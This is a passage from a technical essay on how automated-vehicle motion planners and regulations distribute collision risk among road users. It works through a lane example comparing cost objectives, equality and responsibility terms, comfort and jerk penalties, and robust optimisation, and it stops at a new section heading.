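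The commission also said that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not. This resembles Hübner and White's protection for uninvolved people, but the 2021 law's rules for unavoidable accidents do not include it.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act itself has no rule for choosing between people in a dilemma.

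UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules require driving at least as good as a competent human driver's. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* says members voted to add the same rules to two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept vehicles approved by one another, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such provision. The secretary of the working party behind the rules expected them to take effect in January 2027, though WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would take effect in roughly a month.

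The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the draft that went to the vote, which said that a vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that, if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. This has the structure of a constraint with a fallback objective. But it is unclear what the draft would require when a car can avoid hitting a child only by scraping a van. The car would cause the scrape, which the constraint forbids, but some collision is unavoidable and the scrape is the less severe one.

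A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have clarified what it means to cause a collision. It required manufacturers to analyse the root cause of any collision during testing and, if the driving system had contributed, to show how they dealt with the problem. The proposal would help investigators after a crash, but it would not give a planner a rule for choosing between crashes.

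The UN rules also set no numerical cap on risk. Sidley notes that the draft had no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers instead have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative similarly explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This flexibility is understandable because no single figure suits every road and vehicle, but it leaves manufacturers to propose how much risk is acceptable and regulators to judge each proposal.

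Engineering standards differ on whether to limit risks separately or together. As Koopman and Widen explain, carmakers that follow ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, typically check that no individual hazard creates an unreasonable risk, but the standard does not explicitly require them to calculate the combined risk. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks. If a vehicle had 500 independent hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious injury per trip, each might pass a separate check, but the combined chance of a serious injury would be about one in 2,000 per trip.

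### Limits on who bears the harm overall

Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is an acceptable total risk. They imagine automated vehicles that halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If 10,000 people had died each year, 2,000 of them pedestrians, 5,000 would now die, 4,000 of them pedestrians. Some people would still find this unacceptable despite the lower total.

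A cap on each encounter would not prevent such a pattern. With a cap of 0.015 in the lane, every vehicle drives to 0.75 and exposes A to twice B's expected harm. If A is always a pedestrian, pedestrians always bear twice the expected harm, although no vehicle breaks the rule. A limit on patterns has to apply to the whole fleet, so somebody has to record who is hurt and change the software if one group bears too much of the harm.

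Other harms never enter the vehicle's calculation. Koopman and Widen cite San Francisco's fire department, which reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Some of these vehicles had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. Stopping may have lowered the risk of a crash, but it could also have delayed help for someone far from the vehicle. That harm would be very hard for a planner to estimate, so Koopman and Widen suggest simple rules, such as pulling out of the way whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the software's estimate of collision risk.

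Constraints on patterns can also increase total harm. In the example with 10,000 deaths, keeping the vehicles off the road to protect pedestrians would prevent 2,000 pedestrian deaths a year but allow 7,000 other deaths. It would be better to change the software so that it no longer endangered more pedestrians, even if it then prevented fewer deaths among drivers and passengers. Whether a fleet-wide limit is worth imposing therefore depends on how much of the reduction in deaths would remain once the vehicles complied with it.

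## What changes when the objective counts how harm is shared?

A cap on each person's expected harm does not affect how the vehicle divides harm below the cap. A designer who cares about this division can include it in the objective, so that it influences the choice at every position.

### The lane under other objectives

The simplest change is to minimise the larger of the two expected harms instead of their sum. Moving from x = 0 towards A reduces B's harm, which is the larger of the two until x = 0.6, but beyond that point A's harm is larger and continues to rise. The vehicle therefore chooses x = 0.6, as it does under Leben's rule.

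Another option is to square each person's expected harm before adding, so that the vehicle minimises

(0.02x)² + (0.03(1 − x))²

The slope of this curve is zero at x = 9/13, or about 0.69. Other powers give other positions (all illustrative arithmetic):

| What the vehicle minimises | Position x | Harm to A | Harm to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of harms | 1 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Sum of harms to the power 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.0154 | 0.0069 | 0.0223 |
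| Sum of squared harms | 0.69 | 0.0138 | 0.0092 | 0.0231 |
| Sum of cubed harms | 0.65 | 0.0130 | 0.0106 | 0.0235 |
| Larger harm | 0.6 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 | 0.0240 |

Squaring favours sharing because it is convex, meaning that an extra bit of harm adds more to the objective if the person already bears a lot. If the vehicle moves 0.01 back towards the middle from x = 1, A's expected harm falls by 0.0002 and B's rises by 0.0003, so the plain sum rises. But because B starts from zero, the square of A's harm falls by almost ninety times as much as the square of B's rises, so the sum of squares falls.

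A designer can adjust the vehicle's position gradually by changing the exponent, but not by changing a weight on A's harm in the plain sum. Squaring also makes errors in the coefficients less damaging. The earlier overestimate of A's coefficient (0.031 instead of 0.02) moves a vehicle that minimises the sum of squared harms from 0.69 to 0.48, rather than all the way across the lane.

Compared with minimising the plain sum of harms, minimising the sum of their squares raises total harm by 15%, and minimising the larger harm raises it by 20%. The increase can be much greater when more people are on one side. Suppose a car can expose either one person to a 60% chance of death or ten others to a 15% chance each. The squares add up to 0.36 for the one and 0.225 for the ten, so the car endangers the ten, and 1.5 people die on average instead of 0.6. Squaring still takes some account of how many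 people are at risk. In the earlier case where each of the ten faced a 59% chance, their squares add up to 3.48, so the car would endanger the one person, unlike under Leben's rule.

Squaring the harms does not always produce a compromise. In the earlier example with concave curves, A's harm was 0.02√x and B's was 0.03√(1 − x). Their squares are 0.0004x and 0.0009(1 − x), so the sum is a straight line that is lowest at x = 1, and the vehicle still goes there. Minimising the larger harm would put the vehicle at about x = 0.69, but the total harm there is 0.033, two thirds more than the 0.02 at x = 1.

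The result also depends on whether the designer squares the severity of each injury or the expected harm to each person. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, distinguish equality in expected outcomes from equality in actual ones. Suppose the vehicle's position changes only the chance of hitting A or B, and either collision would cause an injury of severity 1. Squaring the severities and then multiplying by the probabilities leaves both harm curves straight, so the vehicle goes to x = 1. No position could make the actual outcomes equal, because a collision would hurt one person and not the other. To make the vehicle share the risk instead, the designer has to square the expected harms.

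### The risk terms in a working planner

The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues combines several ideas about sharing. The part of its cost that deals with risk is

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

where each w is a weight. J_B is the total-risk term, averaged over everybody. J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over every possible pair. J_M is the worst-off term, and J_R is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger.

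The worst-off term is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on a given path, regardless of how likely it is. It therefore differs from Leben's rule, which compares people's chances of survival. A one-in-a-million chance of an injury of 0.9, for example, counts as worse than a 50% chance of an injury of 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues include the term because a probable minor injury and an improbable fatal one can have the same expected harm. To compensate for ignoring probability, they raise the harm to a power γ of at least 1, which shrinks it because harm lies between 0 and 1.

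In the lane, this term can favour an extreme choice. Suppose A's maximum expected harm of 0.02 is a 10% chance of an injury of 0.2, and B's maximum of 0.03 is a 5% chance of an injury of 0.6. At every position short of x = 1, the vehicle could hit B, so the greatest possible harm is 0.6. At x = 1 it could hit only A, so the greatest possible harm falls to 0.2. With equal weights and no discount for responsibility, the full risk cost is:

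| Power γ | Cost at x = 0.6 | Cost at x = 1 | Position chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.6 |

A term meant to protect the worst-off person therefore puts all the risk on A when γ is 7. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite a published comment arguing that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. They conflict in the lane example, where the equality term favours 0.6 and the worst-off term favours the edge.

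### An equality term can also be all or nothing

Now leave out the worst-off term and keep only the average risk and the equality term. In the lane, these are

J_B = 0.015 − 0.005x

J_E = |0.05x − 0.03|

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Beyond x = 0.6, each further move of 0.1 lowers J_B by 0.0005 and raises J_E by 0.005. The vehicle therefore stays at 0.6 if w_E is more than a tenth of w_B, and goes to x = 1 if it is less. No weight makes the vehicle stop between the two, because both terms change at a constant rate beyond 0.6. If the planner squared the difference instead, the vehicle could stop at intermediate positions. With w_E five times w_B, for example, it would stop at 0.8.

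The threshold also depends on how many people are nearby. With five people on B's side, each with B's expected harm, w_E has to be more than 1.3 times w_B to keep the vehicle at 0.6. The threshold is higher because more people benefit when the vehicle moves towards A, and because in most pairs both people are on B's side and already have equal expected harm. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests. In the lane, equal weights on these two terms would keep the vehicle at 0.6 with one person on B's side but move it to x = 1 with five.

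A very large equality weight creates a different problem. Hall and colleagues point out that minimising inequality alone can select an option that is worse for everybody, which philosophers call levelling down. For example, minimising the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, favours harms of 3 and 3 over harms of 1 and 2 because the first pair is equal.

The planner's equal weights already allow levelling down. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 0.010 and 0.020, and another gives both a risk of 0.021. The average and equality terms add up to 0.025 for the first path and 0.021 for the second. If the paths were otherwise equal, the planner would take the second, although it is worse for both people. This can happen whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, however many people there are. With five people on B's side, no equality weight can both keep the vehicle at 0.6 and rule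 out levelling down. Minimising the sum of squared harms avoids the problem, because increasing anyone's harm always increases the sum.

### Discounting people who caused the danger

The responsibility term reduces the weight on a person's risk by a fraction r, which ranges from 0 for someone with no responsibility to just under 1. Geisslinger and colleagues consider three sources of responsibility. The first is breaking a traffic rule, which the planner detects by checking whether a collision would happen somewhere the person could not legally have reached. The second is the danger that a vehicle's mass brings into traffic, so drivers always have a small r. The third is having had a chance to avoid the collision, as a driver who rear-ends another car usually has.

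Suppose B is a cyclist who has broken a traffic rule, and the planner minimises only the discounted sum

0.02x + (1 − r)·0.03(1 − x)

If r is more than one third, B's coefficient falls below A's and the vehicle goes to x = 0. B's actual expected harm is then 0.03, so the total is 50% higher than at x = 1. If r is just below one third, B bears no risk. A small change in the blame the software assigns can therefore shift all the risk from A to B.

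(The printed formula subtracts the discount from an average without averaging the discount itself. In the lane, this would move the switch to one sixth and reward the planner for endangering anyone whose r was above one half. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to avoid increasing a responsible person's risk without any benefit, and their description of r fits the one-third version.)

The equality term can cancel this effect. If w_E equals w_B, the vehicle stays at 0.6 whatever B's r is, because the equality term changes at least five times as fast as the discounted average. If a designer uses both terms, responsibility may therefore make no difference in cases like this.

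Geisslinger and colleagues hope the discount will deter people from stepping out in front of automated vehicles because they expect the vehicles to stop. But they acknowledge that software cannot easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running from an attacker. Lawlor's rule about safe spaces avoids this problem. The discount is also easier to defend when it only breaks near-ties than when it adds a lot to total harm, as it does in the lane.

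### What the simulations show

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing motion planners. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers had designed others to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the automated vehicle's own risk, and a "standard" one, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the vehicle.

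Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The automated vehicle's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner considerably reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks because collisions injure them more badly. But in the crashes that occurred in the simulation, total harm to other road users was similar under the two planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes. They present these comparisons in charts and do not state the size of the differences, so it is hard to judge how much the ethical planner achieved.

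The test also cannot show what the equality and worst-off terms contributed. The selfish planner ignored other people, so a planner that minimised the plain sum might have reduced their risk just as much.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used the same total-risk, equality and worst-off terms to train a driving policy by reinforcement learning. The policy, EthicAR, chooses a target speed, a sideways position and the time in which to reach them. It is rewarded for making progress and arriving without a crash, but must keep its accumulated risk score below a limit on average. During training, the software penalises risk and increases the penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit. Once the policy is within the limit, training gives it no further incentive to share risk more fairly.

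Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the software replays them more often during training. Li and Okhrin trained the policy on 1,300 scenarios recorded in six American cities and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a selfish version, whose cost included only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard policy with no risk cost. The average risks in the test were:

| Policy | Limit on risk cost | Risk to the vehicle | Risk to others |
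|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

At the strictest limit, the selfish policy reduced the risk to others by 75% compared with the standard policy, and the ethical policy by 82%. Most of the benefit therefore came from counting risk at all, even if only the vehicle's own. The results also varied a lot between scenarios, with the ethical policy having an average of 0.071 ± 0.074.

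At the two stricter limits, the ethical policy was safer for the vehicle too. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving also protects the vehicle's occupants. Another possible explanation is that the same limit was harder for the ethical policy to meet. Its cost included two terms that the selfish policy's cost did not, for a total of three, so the ethical policy may have had to drive more cautiously to stay below 0.6.

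In one test scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard policy tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another, the car and an oncoming vehicle both needed to turn left. The standard policy let the other vehicle go first but came within 0.4 seconds of a collision.

These results depended heavily on the training method. Li and Okhrin also trained two simpler versions of the policy, one without the extra replay of dangerous moments and one without a memory of earlier moments. In these versions, the ethical cost left other people at higher risk than the selfish cost in five of six comparisons. Li and Okhrin attribute this to ineffective training. If they are right, a fairer objective may not produce a fairer policy when training is ineffective.

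In the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a collective planner that averaged everybody's risk spread that risk among them, even though its objective had no equality term. This slowed the vehicle only slightly. In the 547 T-junction scenarios, the collective planner covered 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average, compared with 52.3 for a selfish planner, which counted only the vehicle's own risk. Leaving the vehicle's occupants out of the objective did not reliably give other people more room. A planner that counted only other people's risk stayed an average of 3.6 to 4.0 metres from the nearest road user, compared with 4.1 for the selfish planner, and covered 46.4 to 51.2 metres.

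Tolksdorf and colleagues are only partly right to criticise the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring differences between the risks that the two parties to a collision face. The planner's harm formula gives the lighter vehicle a larger change in speed, and so more harm, but the planner leaves out differences in how well each party can predict where the other is going. A driver may be much less able to do this than an automated vehicle, for example when the vehicle is in the driver's blind spot. Tolksdorf and colleagues include this kind of uncertainty, but set its level by hand because models that estimate it are still at an early stage.

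### Which comparisons each objective needs

All these objectives compare harms to different people, but they require different comparisons. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) work out what each objective assumes, using results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual interests into a collective decision. Hall and colleagues extend this work to systems that make decisions repeatedly.

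Both papers start from a few basic requirements. If one option is better for everybody, the objective must prefer it. The ranking of two options must depend only on how good they are for each person, and not on what other options exist. The form of the objective then depends on which comparisons between people the designer can justify. The positions in the last column are arithmetic for the lane example, treating both people alike:

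| What the designer can compare | Objective | Position x |
|---|---|---|
| One person's gain with another's loss | Sum of harms | 1 |
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Largest harm | 0.6 |
| Both of these | Average harm plus a term for inequality | 0.6 or 1 |
| Neither of these | Product of improvements on a benchmark | 0.5 |

Minimising the sum requires the designer to judge that 0.01 less harm to B offsets 0.01 more harm to A, but not to know who is in more danger overall. Suppose other traffic exposes B to a further expected harm of 0.01, whatever the vehicle does. This adds the same amount to the total at every position, so a vehicle that minimises the sum still goes to x = 1. A vehicle that minimises the larger of the two harms moves from x = 0.6 to x = 0.8, because B is now in more danger.

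Shilov and colleagues give a similar example with commuters. Forty people who were delayed on an earlier stretch of road join forty who are just setting out, and the two groups share a fast road and a slow one. If the objective is the sum of delays, it does not matter who takes the fast road. Adding a term for the longest delay favours the people who were delayed earlier.

Minimising the larger harm requires only a judgement about who is worse off. Squaring both harms, or stretching the scale in any other way that preserves their order, leaves the vehicle at 0.6. This is useful if a designer believes that one injury is worse than another but cannot say whether it is twice or ten times as bad.

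The product is for cases where the designer cannot compare people at all. It multiplies each person's improvement over a benchmark, such as their worst possible outcome. In the lane, the improvements are 0.02(1 − x) for A and 0.03x for B, and their product is greatest at x = 0.5. B's greater vulnerability has no effect because the method assumes that nobody can compare B's scale with A's. That assumption would be strange for injuries, which doctors and regulators routinely compare, but it is more plausible for delay or discomfort. Geisslinger and colleagues measure everyone's harm as the probability of serious injury, so their planner can reasonably compare both gains and levels across people.

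Even that does not allow a gradual compromise in the lane. When the designer can compare both gains and levels, the objective is the average harm plus an inequality term, and doubling the difference between each person's harm and the average must double that term. With two people, one person's harm is always as far above the average as the other's is below it, so the term is proportional to the gap between their harms. In the lane, this gap changes at a constant rate on either side of 0.6. The objective is therefore two straight lines that meet at 0.6, and the vehicle goes either to 0.6 or to an edge. This applies to every objective of this type, including the planner's combination of average risk and equality.

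This result does not apply to squared harm, because squaring also assumes a meaningful zero. If other traffic exposes both A and B to an extra 0.01 of harm, a vehicle that minimises squares moves from 0.69 to 0.77. The choices under the other objectives in the table do not change, provided the benchmark for the product includes the same extra harm. Being uninjured is a natural zero, but a designer who squares harms still has to decide whether to include the risks people face from other vehicles.

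### Claims of different strengths

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose Ethical Valence Theory, under which everybody near a vehicle has a moral claim on how it behaves. The vehicle should respond to each claim in proportion to its strength. A pedestrian's claim to safety may be stronger than a passenger's, for instance, if the pedestrian would be more seriously hurt. In an unavoidable collision, the vehicle should act on the strongest claim.

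Evans and colleagues argue that passengers also have a special claim, because they may see the car as acting on their behalf and expect it to show some partiality towards them and their family. This claim is one consideration among several, so it does not entitle passengers to protection regardless of the harm to others. But it could conflict with the European Union's rule against favouring the people inside the vehicle.

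In this theory, as in utilitarianism, it matters how each action affects people's welfare. But the theory also draws on the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. On this view, as in Rawls's objection to utilitarianism, a worse total is not in itself a reason to reject a principle. Evans and colleagues leave this reasoning to the designers, who choose the principle that the vehicle applies.

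The theory's recommendation in the lane depends on how designers measure the strength of a claim. If designers use the most a person could lose, B's claim is always stronger (0.03 against 0.02), so acting on the strongest claim moves the vehicle to x = 1. If they use the harm a person would face at the vehicle's current position, B's claim is stronger below x = 0.6 and A's is stronger above it, so the vehicle stops at 0.6.

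Evans and colleagues also want the vehicle to satisfy as many claims as possible. This can conflict with acting on the strongest claim, for example when one person with a strong claim is on one side and five people with slightly weaker claims are on the other. They present the theory as a framework that can accommodate different moral positions, and describe their settings as examples. They want regulators to use it to explore what would happen if vehicles followed a particular position, and whether the public would accept the results.

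## What changes when abrupt or extreme control is penalised?

An equality term moves the vehicle away from the edge of the lane because of how harm is distributed between A and B. A designer can instead penalise extreme choices directly, regardless of who gains or loses. Engineers call such an added term regularisation. The vehicle then minimises total expected harm plus a penalty on choices that are abrupt, overconfident or far from some reference position.

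### Three penalties in the lane

Take the middle of the two-person lane, x = 0.5, as the reference. With a quadratic penalty, the vehicle minimises

0.03 − 0.01x + (λ/2)(x − 0.5)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty (not the aversion to harm that Richens and colleagues measured with the same letter). Moving towards A lowers total harm at a constant rate of 0.01 and raises the penalty at a rate of λ(x − 0.5). The two rates are equal at

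x = 0.5 + 0.01/λ

With λ = 0.05, the vehicle stops at x = 0.7. With λ at or below 0.02, the formula gives a position at or beyond the edge, so the vehicle still goes to x = 1.

An absolute-value penalty, λ|x − 0.5|, grows at a constant rate as the vehicle moves away from the middle. If λ is above 0.01, even the first centimetre adds more penalty than it removes in harm, so the vehicle stays in the middle. If λ is below 0.01, every centimetre reduces the total, so the vehicle goes to the edge.

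With an entropy term, the vehicle chooses its position randomly from a probability distribution. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and the vehicle uses the distribution that minimises average total harm minus T times the entropy, where T is called the temperature. Each position x then has a probability proportional to exp(−H(x)/T). At T = 0.01, the average position is 0.58, but the vehicle picks a position in the tenth of the lane nearest A 15% of the time and in the tenth nearest B 6% of the time.

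All these figures are illustrative arithmetic:

| Penalty | Strength | Position x | Harm to A | Harm to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | λ = 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Quadratic | λ = 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.0230 |
| Quadratic | λ = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.0240 |
| Absolute value | λ = 0.009 | 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Absolute value | λ = 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.0250 |
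| Entropy | T = 0.001 | 0.90 on average | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.0210 |
| Entropy | T = 0.01 | 0.58 on average | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.0242 |

Only the quadratic penalty gives a fixed position that changes gradually with its strength. But how far the vehicle moves also depends on the size of the expected harms. If both people's expected harms were a tenth as large, a vehicle with λ = 0.05 would stop at 0.52 instead of 0.7, although B would still be one and a half times as vulnerable as A. With ten people on B's side, the same vehicle would go all the way to A, because moving toward A would reduce total harm 28 times as fast as it does with one person on B's side. Unlike a cap, the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee A any protection.

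### Penalties on jerk

Motion planners usually penalise how a vehicle moves, not where it ends up. Passengers feel acceleration, and they also feel jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) gives a common form of the cost:

J = w₁∫a² dt + w₂∫j² dt

where a is acceleration, j is jerk, and the integrals add up their squares over the journey. The three-vehicle study by Wang and colleagues adds a squared-jerk term to total harm in the same way.

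A jerk penalty can make a collision much more severe in an emergency. The earlier car is travelling at 15 m/s, 12 metres from an obstacle, and can brake at up to 8 m/s². If braking builds up to that rate over 0.2 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s. If it builds up over one second, the squared-jerk term falls by at least four fifths, but the impact speed rises to 12.1 m/s. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) cites limits of 1 m/s³ for comfortable jerk and 2 m/s³ for acceptable jerk, and classes anything higher as unsafe. If the car kept its jerk within 2 m/s³, it would hit the obstacle at 14.3 m/s.

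The crash would also be far less comfortable than the braking. In a simulation from *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), a vehicle that reacted too late to a lane change hit another vehicle, with a peak deceleration of 18.8 m/s² and a jerk of 41 m/s³. A vehicle that predicted the lane change and braked early slowed gradually. A planner that counted the discomfort of a crash would therefore often choose hard braking as the more comfortable option, though predicting the lane change early would be better still.

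In the lane, penalising jerk or sideways acceleration would not help A, since a car with enough time can reach x = 1 while steering very gently. A designer who wants to limit A's share of the risk has to penalise the position or the harm.

Penalties on control can also stop software from learning. Seyde and colleagues trained simulated robots on tasks that gave a reward only for success. When they added a penalty on large actions, ordinary policies learned to avoid the penalty by doing very little, and never found the reward. Policies limited to the two extremes of each control still solved these tasks, since they could not avoid the penalty by moving gently. In other tests, penalties made a four-legged robot move more smoothly, but the robot did its original task less well and coped only slightly better with disturbances.

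Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, object that a jerk penalty makes violations rarer without ruling them out. In the driving simulator they studied, a policy could go from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. To avoid collisions, policies learned last-second manoeuvres that no real passenger would accept, so their safety scores depended partly on the simulator allowing those manoeuvres.

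Their solution limits acceleration and jerk by recalculating the permitted range of commands at each step and spreading the policy's options across it, which kept comfort violations below 1%. Clipping each command to the limits works badly at speed, because so many commands exceed them that the policy is effectively left with only the extremes. Limiting acceleration and jerk makes simulated driving more realistic, but a real car that could never exceed a comfort limit would hit some pedestrians it could have avoided by braking harder.

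### Dropping comfort in an emergency

Some designs, such as the planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues, avoid this problem by switching objectives. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes an emergency mode whose only criterion is safety. The car heads for a safe spot and stops as fast as possible, and it takes ethical issues into account if it cannot avoid a collision. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025) describes an emergency steering controller with more freedom of control, which lets it manoeuvre more aggressively.

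In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), by contrast, the emergency stop sacrifices comfort because several components have failed and the vehicle lacks the information it needs for a better manoeuvre, so it brakes as quickly as possible. This may be the best it can do, but the three-car example shows that such a stop can injure the people behind.

A car that switches objectives in an emergency needs a test for when the emergency begins. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines zones of risk by comparing the distance a car needs to stop comfortably with the shortest distance in which it can stop. At 15 m/s, a car needs about 56 metres to stop at a gentle 2 m/s² but only 14 at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian might step out 30 metres ahead, the car should not limit itself to gentle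 braking. It could also slow down before it reaches the place where a pedestrian may be hidden, and might then never need the emergency mode.

### Penalising anticipated danger

A designer can also penalise the danger that leads to abrupt manoeuvres. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, train a driving policy with a signal they call "fear":

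F = βc + (1 − β)σ

Here c is the predicted probability of a collision or of leaving the road, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. During training, the software penalises fear, strengthening the penalty when average fear is above a target and weakening it when average fear is below. If fear passes a threshold, an expert controller takes over, and the policy learns from what the expert does. The threshold is lower in situations the software has been predicting badly.

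Hu and colleagues tested the policy on 100 scenarios based on recorded traffic, which they altered so that other vehicles behaved dangerously. The policy crashed in 13.2% of them, compared with 43.8% for a standard policy and 29.0% for an earlier method that also predicts danger. Its average acceleration was 1.29 m/s², compared with 1.91 m/s² for the standard policy, and it drove only about 5% more slowly.

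The penalty alone does not explain the improvement, because the policy also learned from the expert's takeovers. Some of these were abrupt, such as an aggressive lane change to the right. Penalising danger can therefore teach a policy to use extreme control when necessary, while making those situations less common. But this safety signal penalises every collision equally, regardless of who is hit, so it would not help a vehicle choose between A and B.

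### What does the penalty stand for?

With λ = 0.05, the vehicle accepts 0.003 more estimated harm than necessary. The penalty could represent comfort, danger to other people or doubt about the estimates. The formula is the same in each case, but whether the extra harm is defensible depends on which one the penalty represents.

Comfort is a poor justification for the penalty. If a harm of 1 is a death, avoiding a harm of 0.003 is worth $28,200 at the official value Goodall cites, and a few seconds of passenger comfort are not worth that much. Comfort can reasonably count in ordinary driving, where a gentler manoeuvre may change anyone's risk by less than one in a billion. But when the harm to people is substantial, as it is in the lane, a comfort term should not change the vehicle's choice.

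Abrupt motion can also hurt people. A sharp swerve may startle another driver into a crash, and hard braking can throw standing bus passengers off their feet. Suppose moving to x causes these people an extra expected harm of 0.025(x − 0.5)², which equals the quadratic penalty with λ = 0.05. With this harm included, the total is 0.024 at x = 0.7 and about 0.026 at x = 1. The vehicle that stops at 0.7 therefore does minimise total harm, and it appeared to cause 0.003 more only because the original estimate left these people out.

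If this is the reason for the penalty, its size should depend on who is exposed. A bus with thirty standing passengers needs a large penalty, while an empty car with nobody nearby needs almost none. A fixed λ would be wrong for at least one of them, so estimating the harm from abrupt motion and adding it to the total harm would be better.

### Doubt and the worst case

The remaining justification is doubt about the estimates. Engineers often deal with doubt through robust optimisation, which chooses the option with the best worst case over some set of possible errors. In regression, the statistical method of fitting a formula to data, this can amount to adding a penalty. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) works out when

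max g(z + Δβ) = g(z) + λh(β)

β is the list of coefficients to be chosen, z is how far the formula misses the data, and g measures how bad that miss is. Δ is an unknown error in the data, and the maximum is taken over all errors considered possible. When the equation holds, guarding against the worst error is the same as penalising large coefficients. The equation always holds for some combinations of g and the set of errors, but for others the penalty gives only an upper limit on the worst case.

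The lane has a similar link. Moving from the middle to x changes the total by m(x − 0.5), where the vehicle estimates m as −0.01. If m could be wrong by up to δ in either direction, the worst possible change is

−0.01(x − 0.5) + δ|x − 0.5|

This is an absolute-value penalty with λ = δ. The vehicle stays in the middle if δ is above 0.01, which is exactly when it cannot determine which side is safer.

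This result assumes that the vehicle compares every position with the middle. If it instead minimises the worst possible total, it can end up at an edge. Suppose A is in shadow and A's coefficient could be anything up to 0.035, while B is in plain view and B's coefficient is known to be exactly 0.03. The worst total is then 0.03 + 0.005x, so the vehicle drives as close as possible to B, even though B is probably more vulnerable than A. A penalty on uncertainty, such as the one in Hu and colleagues' "fear" signal, could have the same effect.

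A third method needs no reference position. For each possible error, the vehicle's regret is the difference between the total where it drives and the lowest total it could have achieved. If it minimises its largest possible regret and δ is at least 0.01, the best position is

x = 0.5 + 0.005/δ

This matches the quadratic penalty with λ = 2δ. If each coefficient could be wrong by up to half its value, then δ = 0.010 + 0.015 = 0.025 and the vehicle stops at x = 0.7, as it does with λ = 0.05. Its largest possible regret is then 0.0105, compared with 0.015 at x = 1. If neither coefficient could be wrong by more than 20%, the vehicle would go to x = 1, because no error of that size could make A's side the more dangerous one. The penalty should shrink as the estimates improve, so a fixed λ is hard to defend here, as it is for abrupt motion.

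However, doubt alone does not justify moderation. *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* (2023) averages over the possible errors instead of preparing for the worst one. In regression this can still produce a penalty, because the loss squares the errors and so they do not cancel out. In the lane example, if m is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors cancel, so the average total is still 0.03 − 0.01x and the vehicle still goes to x = 1. A designer who stops it at 0.7 accepts slightly more harm on average to avoid the worst mistakes. That is reasonable if the estimates have not been well tested, but it is a moral choice about risk as well as a statistical one.

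### Drawing lots

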